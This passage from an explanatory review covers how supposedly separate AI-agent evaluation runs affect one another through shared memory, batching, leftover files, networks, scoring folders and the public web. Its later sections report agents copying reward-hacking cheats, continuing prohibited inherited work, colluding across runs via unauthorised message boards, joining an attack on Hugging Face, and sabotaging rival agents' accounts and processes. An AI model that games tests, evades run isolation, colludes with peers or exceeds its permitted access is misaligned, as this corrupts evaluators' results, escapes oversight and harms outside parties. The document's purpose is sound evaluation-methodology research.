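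Anthropic recommends setting the limit above the guarantee, with a gap small enough that scores at both levels agree within the noise. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount, the same ratio as in this example. This is good advice about how hard the test should be, but a container can use the extra 8 GB only when other containers aren't using it. On a full machine, the recommendation therefore replaces crashes at a fixed limit with crashes that depend on what else is running.

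Setting both figures to 4 GB would stop containers from taking one another's memory but bring back the crashes from brief spikes. Setting both to 12 GB would prevent both problems, but only five containers would fit. A compromise that leaves room for more containers is to keep the gap between the figures and run eight containers instead of 16. The machine can then absorb four peaks at once even if the other containers use 4 GB each, and the chance of a shortage at a given moment falls from 28% to about one in six million. Anthropic's advice therefore works well as long as the guarantees don't add up to all of the machine's memory.

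### Varying the number of runs

*AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) varied concurrency by giving agents 60 tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and repairing software, and running one, two, four or eight at a time on the same computer. Each task had its own container. In one condition the language model also ran on that computer, and in another it ran in the cloud while the tools stayed local. The table gives the number of successes out of 60 in three repeats on a workstation with a powerful graphics card.

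| Where the model ran | One task at a time | Eight at a time |
|---|---|---|
| On the workstation | 35, 35, 41 | 12, 12, 11 |
| In the cloud | 50, 47, 49 | 48, 48, 43 |

Running eight tasks at once with the local model cut successes by about two thirds. Tasks using a cloud model competed for the same processors, memory and disk, but their successes fell only a little, so the drop came mainly from sharing the local model.

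The KV cache is the memory area where a model server stores its calculations on text it has already processed. On this workstation it could hold 65,536 tokens (pieces of text), the maximum for one agent. Eight agents shared it, leaving an average of 8,192 tokens each. In the main run with eight tasks at a time, 32 of the 60 tasks ended in errors because the cache had no room for the agent's context, sometimes when the agent was well below its own maximum.

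Han and colleagues also tested a slower computer with a cache eight times as large. It had no such errors, but successes with the local model still fell from 31 to 22, and 20 tasks ran out of time.

These are small machines, and the size of the drop depends on how the researchers set up the cache. A large provider would have more memory and might queue requests instead of letting them fail. The experiment still shows that the same model can score 35 or 12 on the same tasks depending on how many run at once. An operator might prefer eight at a time, because the workstation completed 4.6 tasks an hour that way instead of 2.1, but the lower score would badly mislead an evaluator.

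Retries can hide this kind of damage. Zhang and colleagues ran many agents on machines with too little memory for all of them, and restarted any that crashed or timed out, up to five times. In one set of tests using recorded runs, only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded without memory control, but every task eventually finished. In tests with live models, memory control made little difference to accuracy, but runs without it took longer. A crowded machine may therefore make runs slower and more expensive without lowering the score.

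Comparisons between whole set-ups are less informative. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent succeeded in 8 of 48 attempts (16.7%) on a hosted notebook and 25 of 168 (14.9%) on a workstation that ran jobs in parallel for most of the tests. The number of graphics cards and the use of containers also changed, so the effect of concurrency can't be isolated from these results.

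### Slower runs and time limits

Suppose a run normally takes 50 minutes and has a limit of 60. If other runs on the same machine make it take a quarter longer, it needs 62.5 minutes and fails, even though the agent has made no mistake.

Many agents work close to their time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% with one harness to 68% with another. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with a simpler one called Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time, so the difference was mainly one of speed. The researchers didn't test slowdowns caused by neighbouring runs, but their results suggest that a modest slowdown could lower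 some agents' scores by many points.

Slowdowns can also mislead an agent about its own work. Some tasks ask the agent to make a program faster, so it times several versions and keeps the best. If a neighbouring run slows the machine during one of these tests, the agent may reject the fastest version. *TideSand* (2026) repeated ten tool calls ten times each with different amounts of processor power and memory, and found that smaller allocations made the times longer and more variable. It also compared final scores on machines that strictly reserved resources and machines that allocated more than they had. Some scores were higher on the overallocated machines and others were lower, so contention does not always lower an agent's score.

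The effect on the published score also depends on how evaluators classify failures. *TerminalWorld* reports one success rate over all attempts and another that excludes attempts in which the harness failed before the agent started. Both count timeouts as agent failures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs that an outside service interrupted, but scores those in which the agent used up the memory. This is reasonable on its machines, which have about 2 TB of memory each. On a crowded machine, a record that the system killed a process for lack of memory wouldn't show which process caused the shortage.

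### Other requests in the same batch

Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and so should always give the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, September 2025) traces nondeterminism mainly to batching. A server processes several requests together to make better use of its hardware, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds up long lists of numbers.

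The order of addition matters because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and the first 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 also leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a language model, such differences slightly change the probability of each token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can reverse which is more likely, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different token.

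Horace He asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

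Horace He showed that a model server gives the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. A user controls only one of those requests and the rest come from other users, so the same request can produce different results. The unpredictable order in which graphics processors finish parallel work had been a common explanation for this variation, but it is not the main cause.

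Later work by LMSYS supports this result. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for SGLang, a widely used inference program. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one with the fix. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that batches are not the only cause. Even when every request was sent alone, the output could change when the server reused stored calculations for the start of a prompt. Whether those calculations are available depends on earlier requests, so this is a kind of carryover.

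The fix slows the server. In He's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing identical outputs could cut a server's speed by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. *CoRun* (2026) avoids much of this slowdown by keeping the shape of the calculations fixed, and was 15% to 324% faster than the earlier approach on three large models.

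One different word can lead an agent to make a different tool call and then reach a different solution. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated attempts at the same programming task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. But there is little reason to expect the new path to be worse on average. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary with batch size and hardware, and found large effects only for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. The variation was similar across models, so it probably doesn't explain why one model scores higher than another.

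Scale, an AI company, saw scores on the same evaluation change by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. It suggests that other users' requests can cause a query to go to the wrong specialised part of a model. Scale did not test this explanation, and it acknowledges that providers also change their models without notice, which could produce the same result.

Most evaluators would do better to spend their money on repeated runs than on making outputs identical. The exception is an experiment on a suspected race. If the model gives the same answer whenever it sees the same context, a researcher can change one thing, such as when another run writes data, and be more confident that it caused any change in behaviour.

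## How can runs meant to be separate still affect one another?

Evaluation runs can affect one another through anything the harness doesn't replace between them, such as a folder, an account, a network or a public web page. Several of these can still affect later runs long after the first has ended, so running tasks one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The last column of the table is partly inference, because few of the documented cases include a measured effect on scores.

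| Route | Do the runs have to overlap? | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover files and version history | No | Up if they contain a solution, down if they break the setup |
| Shared application accounts | No, but overlap adds races | Usually down |
| Common networks | Yes | Down if services collide, possibly up if agents exchange answers |
| Shared scoring folders | Usually | Up or down, because one attempt can get another's grade |
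| The public web | No | Unclear |

### Leftover files and version history

In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history of previous trials. Restoring the files to their original contents doesn't erase that history. If an earlier run committed its solution, a later run can read it in the history, even though the code contains the original fault again.

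When evaluators reuse a repository, an agent may find a solution in its history from a run that ended days before. This advantage raises scores, and it can grow as evaluators repeat a task, because each attempt may add another solution to the history. Programmers often read the history when they investigate a fault, so an agent could gain this advantage without trying to cheat. An evaluator can prevent it by building a new repository with a new history for each run, instead of cleaning up the used one.

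Clearing only the working folder between runs can also leave material elsewhere on the machine. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tested how different instructions affect agents on scientific tasks, ran its agents in containers on the cloud service Modal. When Modal reused a container, the working folder was empty, but installed packages, temporary files and the administrator's home folder remained. Agents installed packages in 90 runs, so some later runs may have started with software an earlier agent had installed.

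A package left by an earlier agent could raise a score by saving installation time, since each run was limited to 35 minutes. An earlier agent could also lower a score, for example by replacing a library with an incompatible version. The researchers didn't log which container each job used, so they can't tell which runs inherited anything. In two cases an agent listed the contents of folders, but the researchers found no sign that any agent read another run's results.

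Resets are harder to design when a test needs some state to survive. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether a personal assistant that agrees too readily with its user carries the habit into later conversations through its saved files. Those files have to survive until the follow-up conversation, but nothing may pass to another run. The test harness therefore gives each parallel worker its own memory, cache and logs, and each worker discards or restores its sandbox (the closed environment the agent works in) before starting another task.

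### Shared application accounts

Some tasks change an application instead of local files. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, agents use working copies of a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. A harness can give every run a new browser with no saved data, but two runs that log in to the same shop account still share its basket and orders.

Suppose one task is to order a lamp and another is to report the customer's most recent purchase. If the lamp task runs first, the second agent correctly reports a lamp, but its answer is marked wrong because the grader checks it against the shop's original data. This can happen even if the runs don't overlap. If they do, they can also overwrite each other's updates or act on outdated data.

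Shared accounts usually lower scores, because the grader is designed for a site that no other run has changed. They can raise a score if an earlier run has already done the task, such as subscribing the customer to a newsletter.

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) tests agents that adapt as they work through a series of tasks. Its agents worked through 108 WebArena tasks three times. Many of the tasks change a site, so the researchers restored the sites between rounds to keep changes from carrying over. This prevents a task from being affected by its own earlier attempt, but not by a different task earlier in the same round. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the researchers restored the device before every task, which prevents both.

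*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which presents a common framework for web benchmarks, requires a reset of WebArena's sites before each new agent evaluation. This is a weaker rule than a reset before each task, since an evaluation normally includes many tasks. According to the paper, WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in business software, can run many agents in parallel because its design keeps them from colliding.

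Shared sites can also refuse requests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that rate limits on WebArena's sites have prevented agents from completing tasks. A single busy agent could hit such a limit, but this is more likely when several runs share a site or account.

### Common networks

Separate containers can still be on the same network. Researchers at Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, looked for such connections in public evaluation software (Wu, Ying and colleagues, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). In September 2026 they examined 14 deployment cases across 15 public code repositories, with agents for coding, command lines, browsers, desktops, phones and business software. They traced the default settings and published configurations, then ran five tests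 on their own machines to see whether information could cross particular boundaries.

One test used mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent that can run in Docker containers. Its standard setup gives each run its own container but connects the containers to Docker's default network. The researchers created three new pieces of text in one container, and all three reached another container intact, although the two shared no files. The transfer failed when they disabled networking in the receiving container, which could still run local commands.

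This route works only while both containers are running. An agent's score could rise if another agent passed it a correct answer, or fall if the answer was wrong. Wu and colleagues showed that information could travel between the runs, but they used no language model and supplied the address of the other container, so they did not test whether an agent would look for the connection or use it.

In another case, an unintended network connection did affect scores, although it led to part of the grading system instead of another run. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent had to make an application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could contact the server themselves because both were on the same Docker network. After the researchers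 blocked this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

Runs can also interfere with each other on a network without exchanging information. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes three cybersecurity benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, that assume tasks run one at a time. These benchmarks give their services fixed names and ports, the numbered points through which programs connect. If two runs on one machine need the same port, normally only the first can use it. The second run's target may then fail to start, so its agent fails the task because the target was never available.

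To run the benchmarks in parallel, the researchers created a new target for each task and removed the fixed names, which prevents name collisions. They also connected each agent only to its current target's network and disconnected it before it moved to another task, so that it could not see another task's target.

### Shared scoring folders

A run can be isolated while the agent works but lose that isolation when the harness scores it. Wu and colleagues found an example in the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, Scale's benchmark of programming tasks. The software gave each attempt's result files distinct names, but attempts at the same task shared a workspace if they used the same output folder. When the researchers tested the relevant function, one attempt overwrote another's files.

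Suppose two attempts share a workspace, and attempt 1 contains a working repair but attempt 2 does not. If the harness scores both at once, attempt 2's files could replace attempt 1's before the tests start, and the working repair would fail. Attempt 1's files could instead replace attempt 2's, and the faulty repair would pass. If the harness scores them one after the other, the first grade may be unaffected, but anyone who checks it later could find the second attempt's files in the workspace.

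The agents have finished by this stage, so they can't cause or prevent the mix-up. A mix-up between two attempts by the same agent might barely change its average score, but one between attempts by different agents would tend to make a better agent and a worse one look more alike. The test shows only that the software can overwrite files, not that any published score is wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend a separate workspace for every combination of run, task and attempt.

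### The public web

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the live web. In a March 2026 engineering post about Claude Opus 4.6's results on it, Anthropic described an unexpected connection between runs. Some shopping sites automatically create a lasting public page for each search, with the search terms in the page's address. An agent that searched such a site for clues therefore left its query on the web, where search engines could index it and later agents could find it.

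Agents given the same question tend to run similar searches, so a later agent is fairly likely to come across these pages. The pages don't necessarily contain the answer, but a query can show how an earlier agent broke up the question or which answer it suspected. In Anthropic's tests, one agent worked out that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle and that the pages had no relevant content.

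Scores could rise or fall as a result. An earlier agent's guess might save a later one work if it was right, and waste its time if it was wrong. Seeing the pages might also make an agent suspect that the question is part of a test.

These pages are a form of carryover that an evaluator can't reset, because they are on someone else's website. They can also accumulate, so a model tested in December may find traces from every evaluation since March and search a slightly different web than earlier models did. Blocking known pages only partly helps, because each new query can create another page.

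BrowseComp also has leaked answers, a separate problem from the search pages. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of leak as a search that returns a source containing the test question, or a close match, along with its answer. The agent can then copy the answer instead of working it out. This can happen even if no other agent has attempted the question, because people can publish the answers themselves.

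Anthropic's published score corrections concern these unintended solutions and don't measure the effect of the search pages. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two corrections, both dated March 6.

| BrowseComp setup | Original score | Corrected score | How Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Marked three more unintended solutions wrong |
| Several agents working together | 86.81% | 86.57% | Blocked the leaks and repeated 11 questions, of which eight were still correct |

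Both scores fell by 0.24 points, which is about three questions. The correction for the single agent may be slightly too harsh, because it assumes the agent would have failed all three questions without the leaks. In the repeated test, the agents answered eight of 11 correctly. At that rate, the single agent would have got about two of its three right.

Public websites also change for reasons unrelated to other runs. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because the sites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. A falling score on a live-web benchmark is therefore weak evidence of interference between runs. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to freeze the environment at release and avoid websites that keep changing. A frozen environment would also keep out new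 search pages, but it can't test how well an agent searches the live web.

### Which arrangements kept runs apart?

The Tencent audit included several setups that kept runs apart. The table compares them with the connected ones.

| Setup | What connects or separates the runs | What Wu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | Separate containers on one network | Text passed between containers |
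| Harbor with Docker | A separate network for each project | A direct connection failed |
| Inspect's generated Docker settings | No network inside the sandbox | The source code disables networking |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | New data for each trial | Two loads produced independent data |
| WebArena through BrowserGym and AgentLab | Shared sites and accounts | A possible route, which scheduling makes less likely to matter |
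| SWE-bench Pro scoring | One workspace for all attempts at a task | One attempt overwrote another |

A comparison of mini-SWE-agent with Harbor, a tool for running agents in containers, shows that containers alone don't guarantee separation. Both used Docker containers on the researchers' own machine, but only Harbor gave each project its own network. In the Harbor test, the sending container could read its own text, so missing text doesn't explain the failed transfer. As a control in the mini-SWE-agent test, the receiving container tried to read the text before it was sent and found nothing.

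Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, turns off the network in the settings it generates. This prevents runs from affecting one another over the network, but it doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to search the web or download software. A separate network for each run is less restrictive, although two agents with internet access could still leave each other messages on a public site.

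In τ-bench, where agents deal with customers under a company's rules, the data for each trial are held in the program's memory. Loading the data twice gave two independent copies, so a change to one couldn't affect the other. WebArena is harder to copy this way because each copy would need its own working websites and databases. AgentLab, a program that runs web benchmarks, relies partly on scheduling. It accounts for dependencies between tasks, and WebArena's settings prevent repeated runs with different random seeds from running in parallel. Scheduling reduces collisions between overlapping runs, but an order or forum post left by an earlier run can still affect a task that starts later.

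Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which of these arrangements an evaluator used. For example, Terminal-Bench's published experiments ran on the cloud service Daytona, while another research group's instructions for testing terminal agents use Harbor with a different cloud service. Wu and colleagues didn't test how the cloud services separate runs. They recommend that evaluators publish the version of the harness, the system it ran on, the network boundaries and any state that more than one run could write to. They also recommend checking whether information created in one run can reach another, including after the first run has ended.

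A possible route between runs is not evidence that agents used it. For one agent to influence another this way, the first has to leave or send something, and the second has to find it and act on it. Agents have deliberately used other runs' material in some incidents, but Wu and colleagues didn't observe any agents in their audit. They also chose their cases by hand, so the audit can't be used to estimate what share of evaluations have connected runs. It is still useful to evaluators who use one of the audited setups, because closing a route takes little work compared with finding out afterwards whether agents used it.

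Runs can also affect one another without any decision by an agent. For example, the scoring software can overwrite a file, or two services can need the same port. For these faults, the evaluator only needs to know whether the conditions for them occurred, such as two attempts sharing an output folder.

### What the documentation covers

Readers of a benchmark score usually can't inspect the machines, so they depend on what the designers have published. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the papers and official documentation of ten evaluation protocols as they stood on August 15, 2026. They recorded an item as explicit only if a public source stated both the rule and the resources it covered.

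| Protocol | Setting | Reset or deliberate retention | Unfinished operations | Evidence for separate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Websites | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| WorkArena | Business software | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| OSWorld | Desktop computers | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | Explicit | Partial | Explicit |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Explicit | Not applicable | Explicit |
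| ToolSandbox | Simulated tools | Explicit | Not applicable | Partial |
| TheAgentCompany | A simulated company | Partial | Not reported | Partial |
| RE-Bench | AI research | Partial | Not reported | Partial |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| AgentCanary | Agent security | Explicit | Partial | Explicit |

Eight of the ten protocols explicitly described resetting state or deliberately keeping it, but only three gave explicit evidence for treating runs as separate. The difference depends mostly on how much a reset covers. For example, OSWorld restores its virtual machine from a saved copy before each task, but its documentation doesn't address services outside that machine. WorkArena cleans up what it created for a task, but reports no check that the cleanup restored everything.

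Six protocols didn't report what happens to unfinished operations. In RE-Bench, agents can start long computations, and the public sources don't state what happens to any still running when time runs out. A leftover process could distort scores in the same ways as the delayed writes in the replay experiment. The question doesn't apply to τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because the functions that change their state finish before the agent continues. The evidence that ToolSandbox keeps runs separate was still only partial, because some of its tools use outside services.

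Only one reviewer coded the documents. The researchers chose the ten protocols for particular features, not at random. They picked five partly because their descriptions include lasting services, long computations or system monitoring, so the sample may contain more protocols with a risk of unfinished operations than a random one would. The counts reflect only public information about these protocols, and some evaluators may have unpublished safeguards.

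Good documentation for one program doesn't guarantee that related software keeps runs separate. Casheekar and Tangirala counted SWE-bench as explicit partly because its official harness isolates each task in Docker. But an evaluator can use mini-SWE-agent to produce the repairs, and its containers share a network by default. SWE-bench Pro, in which Wu and colleagues found the overwritten files, has its own scoring software despite the similar name.

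Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, written for people who design or use agent benchmarks, includes a check that the benchmark fully clears old data and state before a new task starts. Nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed passed. BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, failed because its database was neither protected against changes nor restored between runs. A query that deleted some records could therefore make a later, correct query return the wrong answer.

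The checklist's results look much better than Casheekar and Tangirala's, even though five benchmarks appear in both reviews, because the checklist's question is easier to satisfy. WebArena passed the checklist because it uses Docker containers and clears their state between runs. Casheekar and Tangirala rated WebArena's evidence for separate scoring as only partial, because its documentation doesn't establish that anything outside the websites is reset. The checklist item also concerns state left over when a new task starts, so a benchmark could pass it and still let two overlapping runs change the same account.

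Even the checklist's own example of leftover state is debatable. In that example, KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory where an agent's program could read them. But the detailed assessment passes KernelBench on leftover state and counts the fault under a different item, on whether agents can access the correct answers. That classification seems better, because the answers came from the benchmark's own reference program and not from another run.

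## What do agents do when they encounter other agents' work?

An agent that finds another agent's work can ignore it, use it, cooperate with the other agent or obstruct it. These choices can affect a score as much as timing does. Agents often joined in misconduct another agent had started, both in experiments and in two incidents during evaluations in July 2026, although one model refused in every test.

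### When timing no longer decides the result

In the example of the two stock orders, the sequence of reads and writes is enough to work out the final figure, but it is not enough to predict the outcome once an agent recognises traces of another. Suppose a harness gives two test runs the same folder by mistake. Run A saves a solution there, and run B finds it and realises that another agent has the same task. B's score now depends on what it decides to do about it.

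| Response | What B does | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Solves the task itself | None, apart from the time B spent reading |
| Use | Copies A's solution | B's score rises if the solution is right and falls if it is wrong |
| Cooperate | Leaves advice for A or for later runs | Other runs' scores change too |
| Obstruct | Deletes or alters A's file | A's score falls if A still needs the file |

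B could also copy the file without knowing where it came from, so one run can influence another without either agent recognising it. But an agent that knows about other agents can look for more of their work and leave messages for them, which can turn an accidental connection between two runs into a regular channel of communication.

### Ignoring other agents

Ignoring other agents' work is ideal when runs should be separate, but in a team it can hide poor coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Agents using the older Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often abandoned changes that conflicted. In teams of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, but few reached the main version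 of the code.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while also editing code that other agents had written. A low conflict rate therefore doesn't show that agents can handle one another's changes, because they may just be editing separate files.

### Copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy one another's cheating, in 17 experiments with six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the test, or reported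 that the test was faulty. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which the harness labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

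The jump from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. The team's instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The 4% figure may also be unusually low, because the teams' behaviour determined which agents saw a cheat. Teams with only honest work in the record may have had problems on which cheating was harder or less tempting.

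A later experiment avoids both difficulties by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

These are better estimates of the cheat's own effect, which is still very large but varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

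An agent might copy a cheat because the record shows a method that works, because the label suggests the cheat is allowed, or because a teammate did it. To separate these reasons, Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna and changed one feature of the record at a time.

| Change to the record | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence about acceptance | 96% | 81% |
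| Add a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 96% | 68% |
| Present the teammate's cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt | 100% | 86% |

Most agents copied the cheat even when they thought it was their own, so peer influence explains only a small part of the effect. Approval matters more, but it isn't necessary. In another experiment, with neither the labels nor the sentence, 54 of 84 agents (64%) still cheated. Vaid emphasises that acceptance works as permission. The results fit that explanation, but they also suggest that simply seeing a working method has a strong effect.

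This makes rejection a weak safeguard. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated too. Deleting rejected work from the record might protect later agents better than labelling it, but Vaid didn't test this.

The influence weakened when an agent's context didn't carry over. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In both experiments, 32% cheated on the second problem if the first record had been empty. Starting each run with a new context therefore removes most of the effect, provided the harness also clears the files.

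Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the overall rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a cheat spread from an agent that had discovered it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents that worked on mathematical proofs and could browse a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and others came across its proofs while looking for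 useful techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the swarm "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes.

Wu and colleagues, whose audit found connections between supposedly separate runs, also tested more harmful behaviour by giving agents another model's unfinished work, which stopped just before a prohibited action, and telling them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents did harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks and 40% to 95% of inherited ones. The rate of harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher with inherited work than when agents were asked directly for the same harmful result. Wu and colleagues put the work directly into each agent's context, so the test measures how agents respond to such work but not how often they would find it.

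### Cooperating across separate runs

Developers often want agents to cooperate. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, they found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. The cooperating agents used about four times as much text and searched more widely, and in the areas both groups searched, they were about equally efficient. But the two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so the cooperating agents found many that the independent agents missed.

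The same tendency is a problem when each run is supposed to be a separate test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, all of which had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that left public offers to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and other material for them to reuse. Later agents found and used this material. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent left the material specifically for others taking the same test.

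AISI's summary doesn't give the number of later runs that used the material, but it records unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. If AISI counted reuse as an unsanctioned action, at most nine later runs used the material. Even a small number matters, because the first agent set out to influence later runs and succeeded.

A much larger incident began the same month, when OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The company started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

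METR, which evaluates AI models, traced how the main board began. The runs all used one internal service for installing software, where agents could see traces of one another's activity. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to cheat. One of these agents left a request for help where others could see it, and more than 50 agents were posting within a few hours.

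Wu and colleagues asked how the agents converged on one board, and considered an unknown channel, common inputs and independent discovery. METR's evidence partly answers the question by pointing to discovery through the shared service. Another board had been active for about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about it, so agents worked out how to communicate at least twice. Repeated discovery is less surprising when the agents are copies of a few models. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their branch of the code.

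It is less clear why the agents so readily looked for one another and cooperated. Agents had used unauthorised boards in training since May, but METR's investigation didn't cover that period. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, suggests that such training may generalise into a habit of complying with peers and copying them. This is plausible, but METR didn't test it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after OpenAI deleted a board, agents created another by a different method.

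Of the 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That rate may not hold for all agents, because only a few per cent of the agents OpenAI started ever used the board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that those that found it were probably already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of influence because the researchers decided which agents saw a cheat.

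The agents' recorded reasoning still suggests that peers made some difference. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had AI models classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The models classified 97 as joining to get information about the scoring system or access to it, and 21 as joining to help other agents. METR didn't check these classifications closely. It found one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and none that tried to alert a human.

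Cooperation also changed individual results. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would see these runs as ordinary failures.

The agents also ran into the same problems as any team that shares files. They posted "hold" messages as informal locks on shared work, but only some agents respected them. One agent found that someone had changed its repository despite a hold, and another gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a plan before going ahead.

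The agents in Vaid's experiments and many of the OpenAI agents could not pass their tasks honestly. Faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe that they couldn't either, although AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour when the intended solution was available. Agents with solvable tasks might have less reason to seek or copy one another's shortcuts, so the rates in this section may not apply to ordinary work.

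### Obstructing other agents

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive incompatible instructions. Each trial used three copies of one Claude model, each working from its own virtual machine. All three had to convert the same Python program, which was on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language. They didn't know about one another at the start. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, each lasting four hours.

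Whichever model they used, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly stopped competing processes and disguised their own programs as another agent's. In some trials the agents later realised that the others were also following instructions. They then explained their aims, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

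Anthropic sorted the outcomes of the trials into four groups: force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

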